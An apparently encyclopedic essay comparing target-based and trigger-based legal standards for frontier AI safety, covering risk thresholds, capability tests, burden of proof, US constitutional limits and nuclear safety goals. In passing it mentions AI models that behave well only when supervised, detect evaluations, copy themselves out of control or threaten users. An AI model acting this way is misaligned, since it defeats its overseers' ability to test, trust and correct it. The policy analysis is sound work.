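# Target-based and trigger-based legal standards for AI safety

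## What a target and a trigger are in a safety law

A safety law can set a target, which obliges someone to keep a product or an activity in a safe condition at all times, or a trigger, which imposes a duty on people or gives an official a power over them only once a stated event occurs. One target, cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), is the US rule that no accessible part of a product for children of 12 and under may contain more than 100 parts per million of lead. A toy above that limit breaks the law even if no child ever falls ill. Aircraft incident reporting has a trigger, because an operator has nothing to report until something goes wrong.

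A target-based standard, or target, such as the lead limit, is a legal duty to keep a system, or the risk from it, in a stated condition at all times. A trigger-based standard, or trigger, such as incident reporting, is a legal duty or power that applies only after a stated event occurs or a stated threshold is reached. Legislators now face the choice between them for artificial intelligence. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because legislatures have to write rules for them with little record of accidents.

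### One duty drafted both ways

Suppose a legislature fears that an AI model could help an untrained person to make a biological weapon. It could write either of these clauses:

> **Target.** The developer shall at all times keep the annual probability that its model contributes to a biological attack killing more than 50 people below 1 in 100,000, and shall maintain written evidence that it does so.

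> **Trigger.** If the developer's testing shows that the model can guide a person without scientific training through producing a biological weapon, the developer must withdraw the model from public use until outside testers can no longer obtain such guidance from it.

Both clauses are invented, but their parts resemble real proposals. The figure of 1 in 100,000 comes from *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to illustrate an acceptable level of risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. The paper's figure for an unprecedented concentration of power is 1 in 1,000. Its table gives no time period for these figures. A statute would need one, because 1 in 100,000 per decade is about ten times as strict as 1 in 100,000 per year.

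The target clause has four parts: a protected condition (no mass-casualty attack with the model's help), a level (how small the chance must be), a duty-holder (the developer, rather than the user or the company that rents out the computers) and a duty to show compliance. In other fields, duty-holders often use a safety case to show compliance. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Six UK industries use this method, according to *Safety Cases* (2024). A legislature could omit the duty to show compliance and the target would still bind the developer, but an agency would then have to find breaches itself.

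A trigger clause needs a condition, a test for the condition, someone who must notice the result, and a consequence. A shorter definition, in use by 2023, treats a safety standard as a triggering condition, meant to track the properties of a particular AI system, plus the obligations that follow. In one example, if a system can replicate autonomously (roughly, run copies of itself and earn enough to pay for the computing), its developer must spend at least 5% of the training cost on a month of security audits before deploying it. This definition leaves out who must notice the result. If a developer has no duty to test, it could have a model that meets the condition for months without anyone being obliged to know.

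The trigger clause relies on a capability evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) starts with an ideal experiment that nobody could run, in which novices with basic equipment and the model try to make and release a weapon, and are compared with a control group that has only textbooks and search engines. Testers instead use laboratory work on a harmless pathogen or, far more cheaply, questions about biology. A model that fails easy questions is probably far from having the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not be close. Results can also mislead, because poor prompting can hide an ability, and a model that has memorised similar tasks can appear to have an ability it lacks.

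For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment paper recommends a buffer, so that the consequence starts when tests suggest that the model is close to having the ability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) adds "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes these tests could still be harmless in the real world, but Karnofsky would have the developer treat it as dangerous because there would be no practical way left to find out.

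A drafter can derive the trigger from the target. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe the steps: choose an acceptable level of risk, build a model of the paths from ability to harm, and then work out the ability at which risk would pass the level and the safeguards that would bring it back down. A toy version of the calculation is

*R = N × p × (1 − s)*

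where *R* is the yearly risk, *N* the expected number of serious attempts per year by people using the model, *p* the chance that the model's help turns an attempt into an attack, and *s* the share of attempts that safeguards stop. Take the level of 1 in 100,000 and assume one attempt every ten years, so that *N* is 0.1. An unguarded model then exceeds the level once *p* passes 1 in 10,000, and the trigger belongs at or before that point. If *p* reaches 1 in 100, safeguards must stop at least 99% of attempts.

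The trigger clause, however, depends only on *p*. If attempts rise from one a decade to one a year, the risk grows tenfold and the developer breaches the target, but the capability test result stays the same. Koessler and colleagues accept that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on the number, skill and willingness of attackers and on society's preparedness. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise cautions that a capability assessment "is not a full risk assessment". The trigger's advantage is that testers can measure capability with today's methods, whereas Koessler and colleagues judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide cases. They advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to use a stated risk level to help set them.

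### Who is covered, and what is switched on

A target or trigger binds only those whom the law covers. A coverage threshold determines who they are, usually by the size of the model or the company. An activation trigger switches on a further duty or power for someone already covered. In public debate, people often confuse coverage thresholds with activation triggers, partly because they call both triggers.

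The most common coverage threshold is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as one multiplication. US state laws on frontier models set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 for its stricter tier. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and the companies that run the computers may be able to check it. But it is a weak guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if lawmakers use training compute at all, it may work best as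 an easy-to-apply first filter.

The argument over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how the confusion arises. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi put coverage first, explaining that developers could ignore almost the whole bill unless they trained such a model, spent $10 million or more adapting one, or ran a very large computer cluster. It was a mistake to read the $100 million threshold as a danger line, because crossing it brought a developer under the bill's duties but implied nothing about whether the model was dangerous.

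A target determines who a safety law covers, and a trigger changes what someone already covered has to do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Training compute is part of the target because it helps determine which developers the deadline can apply to. An incident is the trigger because it starts the 72 hours.

The distinction affects what a law can sensibly measure. Bommasani and colleagues observe that developers know their training compute early, their evaluation results only once a model exists, and the model's effect on the public only after release. A statute that used evaluation results to decide coverage could hardly impose duties on the training that came before. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that if dangerous properties brought a developer under the law, developers would have a reason not to look for them.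 An activation trigger creates the same incentive, but in that case the developer is already covered, so the legislature can order it to run the tests and disclose the results.

### Kinds of trigger and kinds of target

Triggers differ in how close harm is when they take effect. A capability trigger takes effect when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has tried to use it that way. Company safety policies rely heavily on capability triggers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that adds security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction.

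An imminent-danger trigger takes effect when someone judges that serious harm is about to happen. For instance, an inspector who found a model copying itself out of its developer's control might have the power to order an immediate shutdown. This power can work without an agreed list of dangerous abilities, but only if an official is close enough to the system to see the danger and confident enough to act on it.

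An incident trigger takes effect when something has gone wrong or nearly has. Bommasani and colleagues divide a reporting duty into the events that count, the information a report must contain, the people who must or may report, and the people who receive the reports. Compliance with an incident trigger costs companies little because they have to act only when an event occurs, and the reports can reveal harms that legislators did not think to list. The trigger also depends on people reporting candidly, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

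Targets differ in what they fix. A target stated as a risk level fixes how high a chance of harm is tolerated. The level can be absolute, as in the invented clause, or relative to a world without the model. For example, Koessler and colleagues suggest a rule that a system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

A target can instead specify a property of the system, for example that its operator can always shut it down. No one has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but a regulator still has to decide which circumstances "always" includes, such as a power cut, a stolen copy, or a system that resists. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, proposes requiring developers to show that their systems are "safe, well-understood, and controllable". It also concedes that experts do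 not currently know how to show this.

A prohibition is a target that sets the tolerated level at zero. An example is a ban on releasing any model that gives working instructions for a nerve agent. A prohibition with exceptions works differently. *Taking control* proposes to forbid development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer produces affirmative evidence of safety. In practice, this sets a safety target for the largest models and bans their development until the developer shows that they meet it.

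### Other names in use

The names "target" and "trigger" are not settled, and the nearest terms do not match them exactly.

| Term | Who uses it | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A capability trigger, usually voluntary |
| Tripwire | Karnofsky | The condition in a capability trigger |
| Affirmative safety | Wasil and colleagues | A risk-level target with the burden of proof on the developer |
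| Risk threshold, risk limit, risk tolerance | Koessler and colleagues | The level in a target |
| Regulatory trigger | Ball and Ramakrishnan | A coverage threshold |
| Regulatory target | Ball and Ramakrishnan | The thing a law regulates: a model, a use or a company |
| Harm prevention and harm response | Curl and Rozenshtein | A different division, since a capability trigger also aims at prevention |

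"Threshold" is the loosest of these words. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024, a threshold could be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors. In 2023, OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues classify as capability thresholds.

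### Where the forms combine and where they still differ

Few serious proposals use only a target or only a trigger. Breaching a target can trigger further duties. In the scheme that Koessler and colleagues describe, a company whose estimated risk exceeds the target level must add safeguards and estimate again, and it may also have to notify a regulator with power to veto the project. It is just as common for a trigger to impose a target. In the Carnegie Endowment example, a developer may deploy a model that crosses the tripwire only if a determined person would reliably fail to extract weapons advice from it, and may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These conditions are targets because the developer must maintain them for as long as the model exists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025)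 considers a similar design for a conditional treaty, in which developers who want to go above a threshold could offer a safety case that their risk stays under a regulator's maximum.

The two forms still give different results when evidence is missing. If tests on a new model are inconclusive, the developer must hold the model back under the target clause, because it cannot show that the risk is below the required level. The trigger clause lets the developer release the model, since no test has shown the dangerous ability. *Taking control* objects for this reason that company policies built around capability tests "reverse the burden of proof" and let dangerous development continue until the risks are real. The objection about the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when evidence is lacking, is fair. But the claim that development would continue until the risks are real goes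 too far, because a capability trigger with a proper buffer takes effect before anyone is harmed.

Drafters can also shift the burden of proof. A trigger could apply "unless testing rules out" the ability, in which case inconclusive tests would count against the developer. A duty to avoid harm can leave the burden with the state. The final version of SB 1047 did this by requiring reasonable care, and thezvi stressed that no developer would have to prove anything. Which default is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is a question for legal and economic theory.

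The other lasting difference is that a target seems to need more monitoring than a trigger. A developer can fall out of compliance with a target without any visible event, because users find a new way around the model's refusals or more people start to use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that no model is safe in itself and that a widely used system needs continuous monitoring. A trigger with few scheduled tests, such as one round before release and perhaps another after each major change, will miss some crossings of its threshold, because better prompting, further training or access to new tools can bring out an ability that earlier tests missed. Each extra test brings the trigger's monitoring costs closer to those of a target.

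## What legal and economic theory says about the choice

Lawyers mainly distinguish between two ways of wording a legal duty, as a rule or as a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes the content of the duty in advance. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a court or an official to decide the content afterwards. This meaning of "standard" is narrower than the one in "target-based standard", which covers any legal requirement.

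### Rules, standards and principles

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the effort and expense that rules and standards require and who bears them. A rule takes the legislature more work to write, because someone has to study the problem before choosing a number. A standard is easy to write, but everyone who must obey it has to work out what a court would later demand, and the court has to do that work again when a case arrives. People also follow a rule more closely if they can find out how it applies to them with little effort or expense.

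The choice then depends largely on how often the law applies. Suppose that a rule costs $20 million more to prepare than a standard and saves $100,000 in legal advice and court time at each use. The rule pays for itself after 200 uses. A traffic rule would reach 200 uses in minutes, but a rule for five AI developers, each with three major releases a year, would take more than 13 years. By this measure, standards suit frontier AI better than rules. But courts decide what a standard such as "safe" requires only after people have acted, and a ruling that follows a biological attack would come too late to prevent it.

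*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts principles, such as a duty to keep frontier systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. It proposes starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers comply, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. Officials would then decide what a principle requires after the legislature has passed it but before anyone is harmed.

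This advice depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if the assumptions fail. Two of them are in tension. One is that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and the other is that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Judging a developer's safety argument also takes expertise, and a regulator without it may accept whatever the developer submits. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build that expertise urgently, and their scheme would be much weaker without it.

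None of this settles the choice between targets and triggers, because a drafter can make either one precise or vague:

| | Content fixed in advance | Content settled later |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Keep lead in children's products below 100 parts per million | Keep frontier systems safe and secure |
| **Trigger** | Report a listed incident within 72 hours | Take reasonable measures if a model becomes dangerous |

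*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed the law is. When a duty starts to bind is a further question that needs a different kind of analysis.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose a developer or a regulator has to decide whether to withdraw a model for three months. Stopping costs *C* in lost revenue and delayed benefits, whether or not the model was dangerous. Continuing carries a chance *p* of a loss *L* that stopping would have avoided. The expected loss from continuing is *p* times *L*, so stopping is worthwhile when

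p × L > C

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the probability at which to stop:

p* = C / L

American judges have made a similar comparison in negligence cases since Judge Learned Hand set it out in 1947. If stopping costs $5 billion and would avoid a $500 billion loss, p* is 1%, and stopping is the cheaper choice whenever the chance of disaster is higher than that.

The 1% threshold assumes that stopping prevents the loss completely. If stopping prevents the loss only half the time because a rival would release a similar model anyway, p* rises to 2%. The calculation also needs a dollar value for the loss. Nobody agrees on one for human extinction, and a loss of $50 trillion would lower p* to 0.01%. It also assumes that society is risk-neutral, but many people would pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes. Finally, it treats the decision as final. If the three months would produce a decisive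 test result, stopping can be worthwhile even when the probability is below 1%.

Finally, whoever decides must count everyone's losses. A company that would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion has no financial reason to consider the other $450 billion of a $500 billion loss, so its own threshold is 10%, ten times the social threshold. This gap is the basic economic reason for having a law, and it limits what courts can achieve by awarding damages afterwards.

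A cheaper duty has a lower threshold. If $5 million of extra testing would prevent the same $500 billion loss, it is worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 1 in 100,000. If the testing would catch the problem only one time in ten, the threshold rises to 1 in 10,000. A legislature should therefore expect to need several thresholds, requiring testing and disclosure long before it requires a shutdown.

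Wasil and colleagues offer 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative risk level for biological weapons. Under the formula, a $5 billion stoppage at that level makes sense only if the loss would be at least $500 trillion, several times the world's annual output. A legislature that wrote this level into a target would be assuming either a loss that large or a way of complying that costs far less than stopping.

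### What happens when evidence is missing

If everyone knows *p*, the probability that a model causes the disaster, a target and a trigger that both use the 1% threshold lead to the same decision. A model with a 2% chance breaches the target and sets off the trigger, and a model with a 0.5% chance does neither. A trigger that names a capability also leads to the same decision if everyone knows which capability corresponds to 1%.

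The two standards lead to different results when tests are inconclusive, because only a target that puts the burden of proof on the developer then halts the model. Suppose 1,000 models have inconclusive tests, halting a model costs $5 billion, and a disaster costs $500 billion. Halting all of them costs $5 trillion. If 20 of the models would cause a disaster, letting them all run costs $10 trillion, so the target has the better default. If only two would, letting them all run costs $1 trillion, so the trigger has the better default. The right default therefore depends on how dangerous the unclear cases are on average, which people disagree about.

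Better evidence is worth a great deal in both cases. A perfect test would let the developers halt only the dangerous models. If 20 models were dangerous, the test would save about $4.9 billion per model compared with halting every model. If two were dangerous, it would still save about $990 million per model compared with letting every model run.

The burden of proof affects who pays for such a test. Under the target, a developer facing a $5 billion halt is willing to spend millions to show that its model is safe. Under the trigger, the developer has a reason to test lightly, because a bad result costs it $5 billion and an inconclusive one costs it nothing. This is the best economic argument for putting the burden on developers, who also know most about their systems. But the argument holds only if there is a test that a safe model can pass. Without one, the target is a ban that produces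 no information, and developers gain nothing from trying to comply.

### The case for triggers

Many people who favour triggers object to accepting a large and certain burden to avoid a harm that nobody has observed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of this view before criticising it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach grounded in empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. Seventeen researchers wrote in 2024 that if policymakers commit themselves heavily, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks, because no past data exist to check the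 estimates against.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can show that a system meets a target of 1 in 100,000, or even that the chance is below 1%. Their argument therefore doesn't support the assumption that continuing is safe. It counts against writing numerical probabilities into law, whichever side has the burden of proof.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, worry about laws that remain after the reasons for them have gone. Once companies and compliance staff organise themselves around a statute, it stays in force even if it was badly designed. One large state can also set policy for a whole country. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national one, and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms people understood only later.

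Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on courts, which can apply familiar ideas such as reasonable care to new facts. If legislators act anyway, they recommend a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless evidence justifies renewing it, and a sunrise clause, which delays a law until stated conditions hold, such as an agency being able to judge the reports it will receive. A sunrise clause is a trigger that depends on the government's readiness. It guards against requiring reports that no agency can judge, but it also lets a legislature suspend its own law indefinitely by failing to fund the agency. Relying on courts has a larger weakness, because the company in the earlier example would ignore nine-tenths of the damage.

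A legislature can also pass rules now that take effect later, if certain conditions are met. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes statutes that would bring in one set of policies if AI destroys jobs and another if it creates them. For the models themselves, he prefers triggers and sliding scales. A law could ban training data about human psychological weaknesses once models reached a set benchmark, or ban more of it as they improved. Developers would know in advance what each improvement would require of them, and few of the duties would apply at first. Skladany sees AI companies' if-then commitments as promising but insufficient, because they do not cover every company, carry no penalties and leave private firms to decide how much safety is enough.

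His scheme requires legislators to foresee the branches. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can, because AI systems develop abilities their makers did not predict. Schrepel examined eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against 14 criteria for adaptability. Six had escape clauses such as "where appropriate" that made reviews optional in practice, and all eight allowed only the European Commission to start a revision. The AI Act lists technological breakthroughs among the grounds for revising it, but lets the Commission decide whether to act on them.

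Schrepel wants plural triggers, so that a national authority, a technical body or a civil society group could each force a review of the law when a stated threshold is met. His triggers place no new duty on developers, but the idea would also apply to triggers that do, because a single reluctant official can delay those just as easily. Giving more people the power to act would mean fewer missed dangers but more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting when the duty is inexpensive, such as extra testing, but not when it is a $5 billion shutdown.

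The most serious difficulty for triggers is that evidence may arrive too late or in an unusable form. Casper and colleagues point out that the *Challenger* space shuttle flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of warnings. Evidence about AI also comes largely from companies that have a reason to disclose it selectively. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. A capability trigger with a buffer partly answers this objection, but it still fails if testers do not look for the capability or if the danger comes from one that is not on the list. The delay between crossing a threshold and responding adds to the risk.

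### The case for targets

Supporters of targets begin with the burden of proof. Wasil and colleagues propose an approach called affirmative safety, under which developers would have to meet that burden before building or releasing a system. The model comes from industries such as nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect severe core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Passing some tests would not be enough. Wasil and colleagues treat it as a source of risk when a developer does not understand why its system behaves as it does. The physicist Richard Feynman reasoned similarly when he treated unexplained damage on earlier shuttle flights as a warning, even though the crews had come home safely.

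A developer might submit behavioural, cognitive or developmental evidence to a regulator. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, including its responses to testers who try to make it misbehave. Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. For example, a regulator could give a developer two models that behave identically in a set of tests, although one follows instructions only when it detects supervision. The developer would then have to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. Developmental evidence would show that the way developers built the system guarantees certain limits. The regulator would also look at the company, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans.

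Much of this evidence did not exist when Wasil and colleagues wrote. They acknowledged that research on the internals of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees were rare. Opponents can fairly reply that a target that requires such evidence would amount to a ban. Supporters can accept this and still defend the policy if they believe that the average danger of an unproven system exceeds p*. That belief is easier to defend for a system that might escape its developer's control than for a slightly better version of a product that millions of people already use without disaster.

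Casper and colleagues make a narrower case for early regulation. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers do their work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but consider it a reason to hurry with process regulation, which produces that knowledge. Their 15 proposals include registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They add that companies tend to avoid documenting dangers unless they are required to, partly because lawyers warn that an opponent could use the documents in court.

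They also show that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. This is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence and what evidence they would accept, but it does not show that the request is wrong for AI.

Dickinson and Frazier reply that paperwork has costs too. They note that an average US environmental impact statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and that there is little information on whether the statements are worth the expense. In the running example, a $2 million report that prevented the $500 billion loss would pay for itself if the risk of that loss were at least 1 in 250,000. If only one report in a thousand led anyone to prevent the loss, the risk would have to be at least 1 in 250. The case for process regulation therefore holds only if somebody reads the reports and has the power to act on them. If so, a standing duty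 to gather evidence is easier to justify than a general halt or a trigger that nobody has to test for.

### Proxies that stop working

Both forms rely on a measure that can fail. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on the regulation of emerging technologies, describes how lawmakers write rules in terms of a proxy for what they care about. Such a rule can be useless or even harmful if the proxy doesn't match their goal, whether because of careless drafting or a change in technology. The name comes from a problem in AI research, in which a system pursues the goal its designers wrote down instead of the one they meant.

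Training compute is a weak proxy for danger, and Dickinson and Frazier expect it to get worse as many more models than legislators intended pass the current thresholds. Capability tests measure danger more directly but are easier to game. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that any measure degrades once developers optimise for it, and that models can detect the purpose of an evaluation. They doubt that replacing each failed test with a better one is enough, because they see the failures as signs of a wider problem in how companies compete.

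This objection, sometimes raised only against triggers, also applies to targets if a regulator judges compliance by test scores. A developer could keep its score below the limit while the real risk grew. A target defined in terms of actual risk avoids this problem in theory but is much harder to enforce.

How much error is acceptable in a proxy depends on the legal requirement it triggers. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process duties because a mistake there means unnecessary paperwork, and they doubt that governments will have a better measure until an agency can evaluate models well. The same mistake in a law that halted releases could cost billions. Schrepel suggests keeping basic principles in the statute and letting regulators update technical thresholds through secondary rules, which are quicker to change. A drafter could also add a general duty of reasonable care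 to a precise trigger, so that a developer who knows its model is dangerous is still responsible if the model scores below the trigger.

### Bans defined by their outcome

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernández argues against proposals to prohibit any AI that might lead to human extinction. She says a ban defined by its outcome cannot take effect until the outcome has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. She wants legislators to ban precursor capabilities instead, such as a system's ability to copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and to hold companies liable without proof of fault (strict liability). Her model is nuclear agreements, which specify quantities of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

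Hernández is right about any clause that requires proof of the catastrophe itself. But a developer breaches a ban on systems that *could* cause extinction as soon as the risk exists. The invented target in the previous section, with its limit of 1 in 100,000, works this way. Such a clause can legally be enforced before any harm occurs, but the risk is difficult to prove. One of Hernández's own examples supports this reading. Under the EU's data protection law, regulators can fine a company for inadequate security even if no intruder has broken in, although "adequate" is an imprecise term.

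*What could a policy banning AGI look like* suggests that the lack of a definition for AGI may not be an obstacle, since courts apply fuzzy terms all the time. Hernández replies that society can survive a mistaken verdict in a murder trial but might not survive a mistake about AGI, and that companies facing only fines will push to the edge of any law, as they do when avoiding tax. But tax law is full of precise lines, and companies avoid tax by staying just within them. Developers would treat a precise list of capabilities the same way. Precision makes a ban easier to enforce in time, but the limits still need to be set below the danger point.

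### Constitutional limits in the United States

The US Constitution restricts vague laws and some laws that require official approval in advance. Its guarantee of due process forbids a law so unclear that people cannot tell what it prohibits or officials can enforce it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a serious potential risk of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, and the law did not specify how much risk was too much. A bare duty to avoid "unacceptable risk" from AI could face similar objections. A limit such as 1 in 100,000 would specify how much risk is too much, but developers would still have to guess which method of estimating the risk a court would accept.

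Vagueness doctrine is less of an obstacle than *Johnson* alone suggests. The Court said in that case that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a risk standard to what a person actually did. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it had allowed more vagueness in business regulation and in laws with civil penalties, partly because companies can study the law and ask regulators to clarify it. A general safety duty with fines and published guidance would therefore be more likely to survive a vagueness challenge than one with prison sentences.

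Requiring prior approval may also conflict with the First Amendment. Congress can make a drug company prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, but speech has stronger protection. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and to carry the burden of proof. If judges treated the release of an AI model as speech, affirmative safety would conflict with that decision, because it places the burden on the developer. Federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer code, while letting the government regulate what code does when it runs. How far this reasoning covers model weights is unsettled. A law against models that explain how to make a weapon comes closer to regulating information than a law against systems that copy themselves, which looks like regulation of function.

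Emergency powers have firmer support. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt a mining operation immediately when it put the public in imminent danger and provided for a prompt hearing afterwards. An imminent-danger trigger for AI could follow the same design if the statute set out criteria for the inspector and gave the developer a quick appeal.

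Dickinson and Frazier also urge state legislators to respect constitutional limits on regulating conduct in other states, which matters because most AI companies sell nationwide. The Supreme Court weakened objections based on those limits in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) by refusing to strike down a California law on pork sales merely because most of the costs fell on farmers elsewhere.

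## How other hazardous industries have used targets and triggers

Regulators of reactors, oil platforms, aircraft, banks and air pollution had to choose between targets and triggers decades before AI legislators did. To set a target, regulators must decide how safe is safe enough. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the study of risk, posed that question, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) recounts his answer for nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life, and a much lower design target of about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

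Starr thought that engineers should estimate risks and leave society to decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that no society has made that decision for AI, and that AI companies are making it instead. Other industries have also found that a level of acceptable risk is hard to use once somebody has set it.

### Nuclear power's numerical goals

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define it. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how officials first regulated without a numerical standard. They made pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents, calculated the worst consequences and required several layers of protection. A method for calculating a reactor's overall risk became available only in 1975.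 The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led a presidential commission to ask the NRC to explain its safety philosophy.

The NRC adopted two numerical objectives in 1986. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first objective allows an annual risk of 1 in 2 million.

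Nobody could check such a small risk by counting deaths near a plant, so the NRC's advisers and staff worked out engineering measures that would stand in for it:

| What engineers estimate | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year |
| Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Failure of the containment building once the core is damaged | 1 in 10 |

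Engineers estimate these figures by following sequences of failures. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. That sequence damages the core once in 100,000 years, which is a tenth of the allowed frequency of core damage. The NRC's advisory committee thought that no single problem should account for more than about a tenth.

The limit on large releases proved unworkable because the NRC had never defined "large". Its staff tried to define it and concluded in 1993 that a one-in-a-million limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives under any definition. The Commission let the staff stop working on a definition, and they relied on the limits for core damage and containment. A drafter who replaces a target with a proxy can likewise make a law stricter or looser without intending to.

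The goals have never been conditions of a licence. In 1990 the Commission decided that the estimates were too uncertain for that. Instead, the NRC presumes that a plant is safe enough if it follows the agency's detailed regulations. The NRC says that its policy statement "was not a regulation", although it influenced later decisions. This weakens nuclear power as a precedent for affirmative safety, at least in the United States, where a plant does not break the law merely by missing a goal.

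The NRC mainly uses the goals to judge its own rules. If its staff want to impose a new requirement on existing reactors, they generally have to show a substantial gain in safety. Under guidelines from 1995, a change that cuts the yearly chance of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 clearly qualifies, and the staff then compare its costs with its benefits. The target therefore also works as a trigger for the regulator to act.

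By 1990 the NRC had reviewed risk estimates for a sample of plants and found that the estimated risks were lower than the health objectives allowed. The Commission could not tell whether this meant its regulations were too strict. The finding also depends on risk models, and the advisory committee had warned in 1987 that these mostly covered a plant's design and left out how well people ran it. The committee wanted a separate objective for operation, but the Commission accepted that nobody could quantify operation in the same way.

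Even this limited use was possible because reactors contain pumps and valves whose failures engineers can count, their designs change slowly, and the NRC stations inspectors at the plants. A legislature could place resident inspectors at AI developers, but it could not provide comparable failure data, because a language model has no separate part that produces weapons advice at a known rate. The nuclear goals also exclude safeguards matters, such as theft and sabotage, whereas deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI.

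A 0.1% criterion would also suit AI badly because it limits the risk to an individual, while the fear about AI is of one event that kills many people. A system with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million Americans would add only about 1 in 34 million to the average American's yearly risk of death, so it would easily pass the NRC's test for prompt deaths. The advisory committee's first proposal, in 1980, had also limited total deaths and given extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once. A numerical target for AI would need similar provisions.

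### Offshore safety cases in Britain

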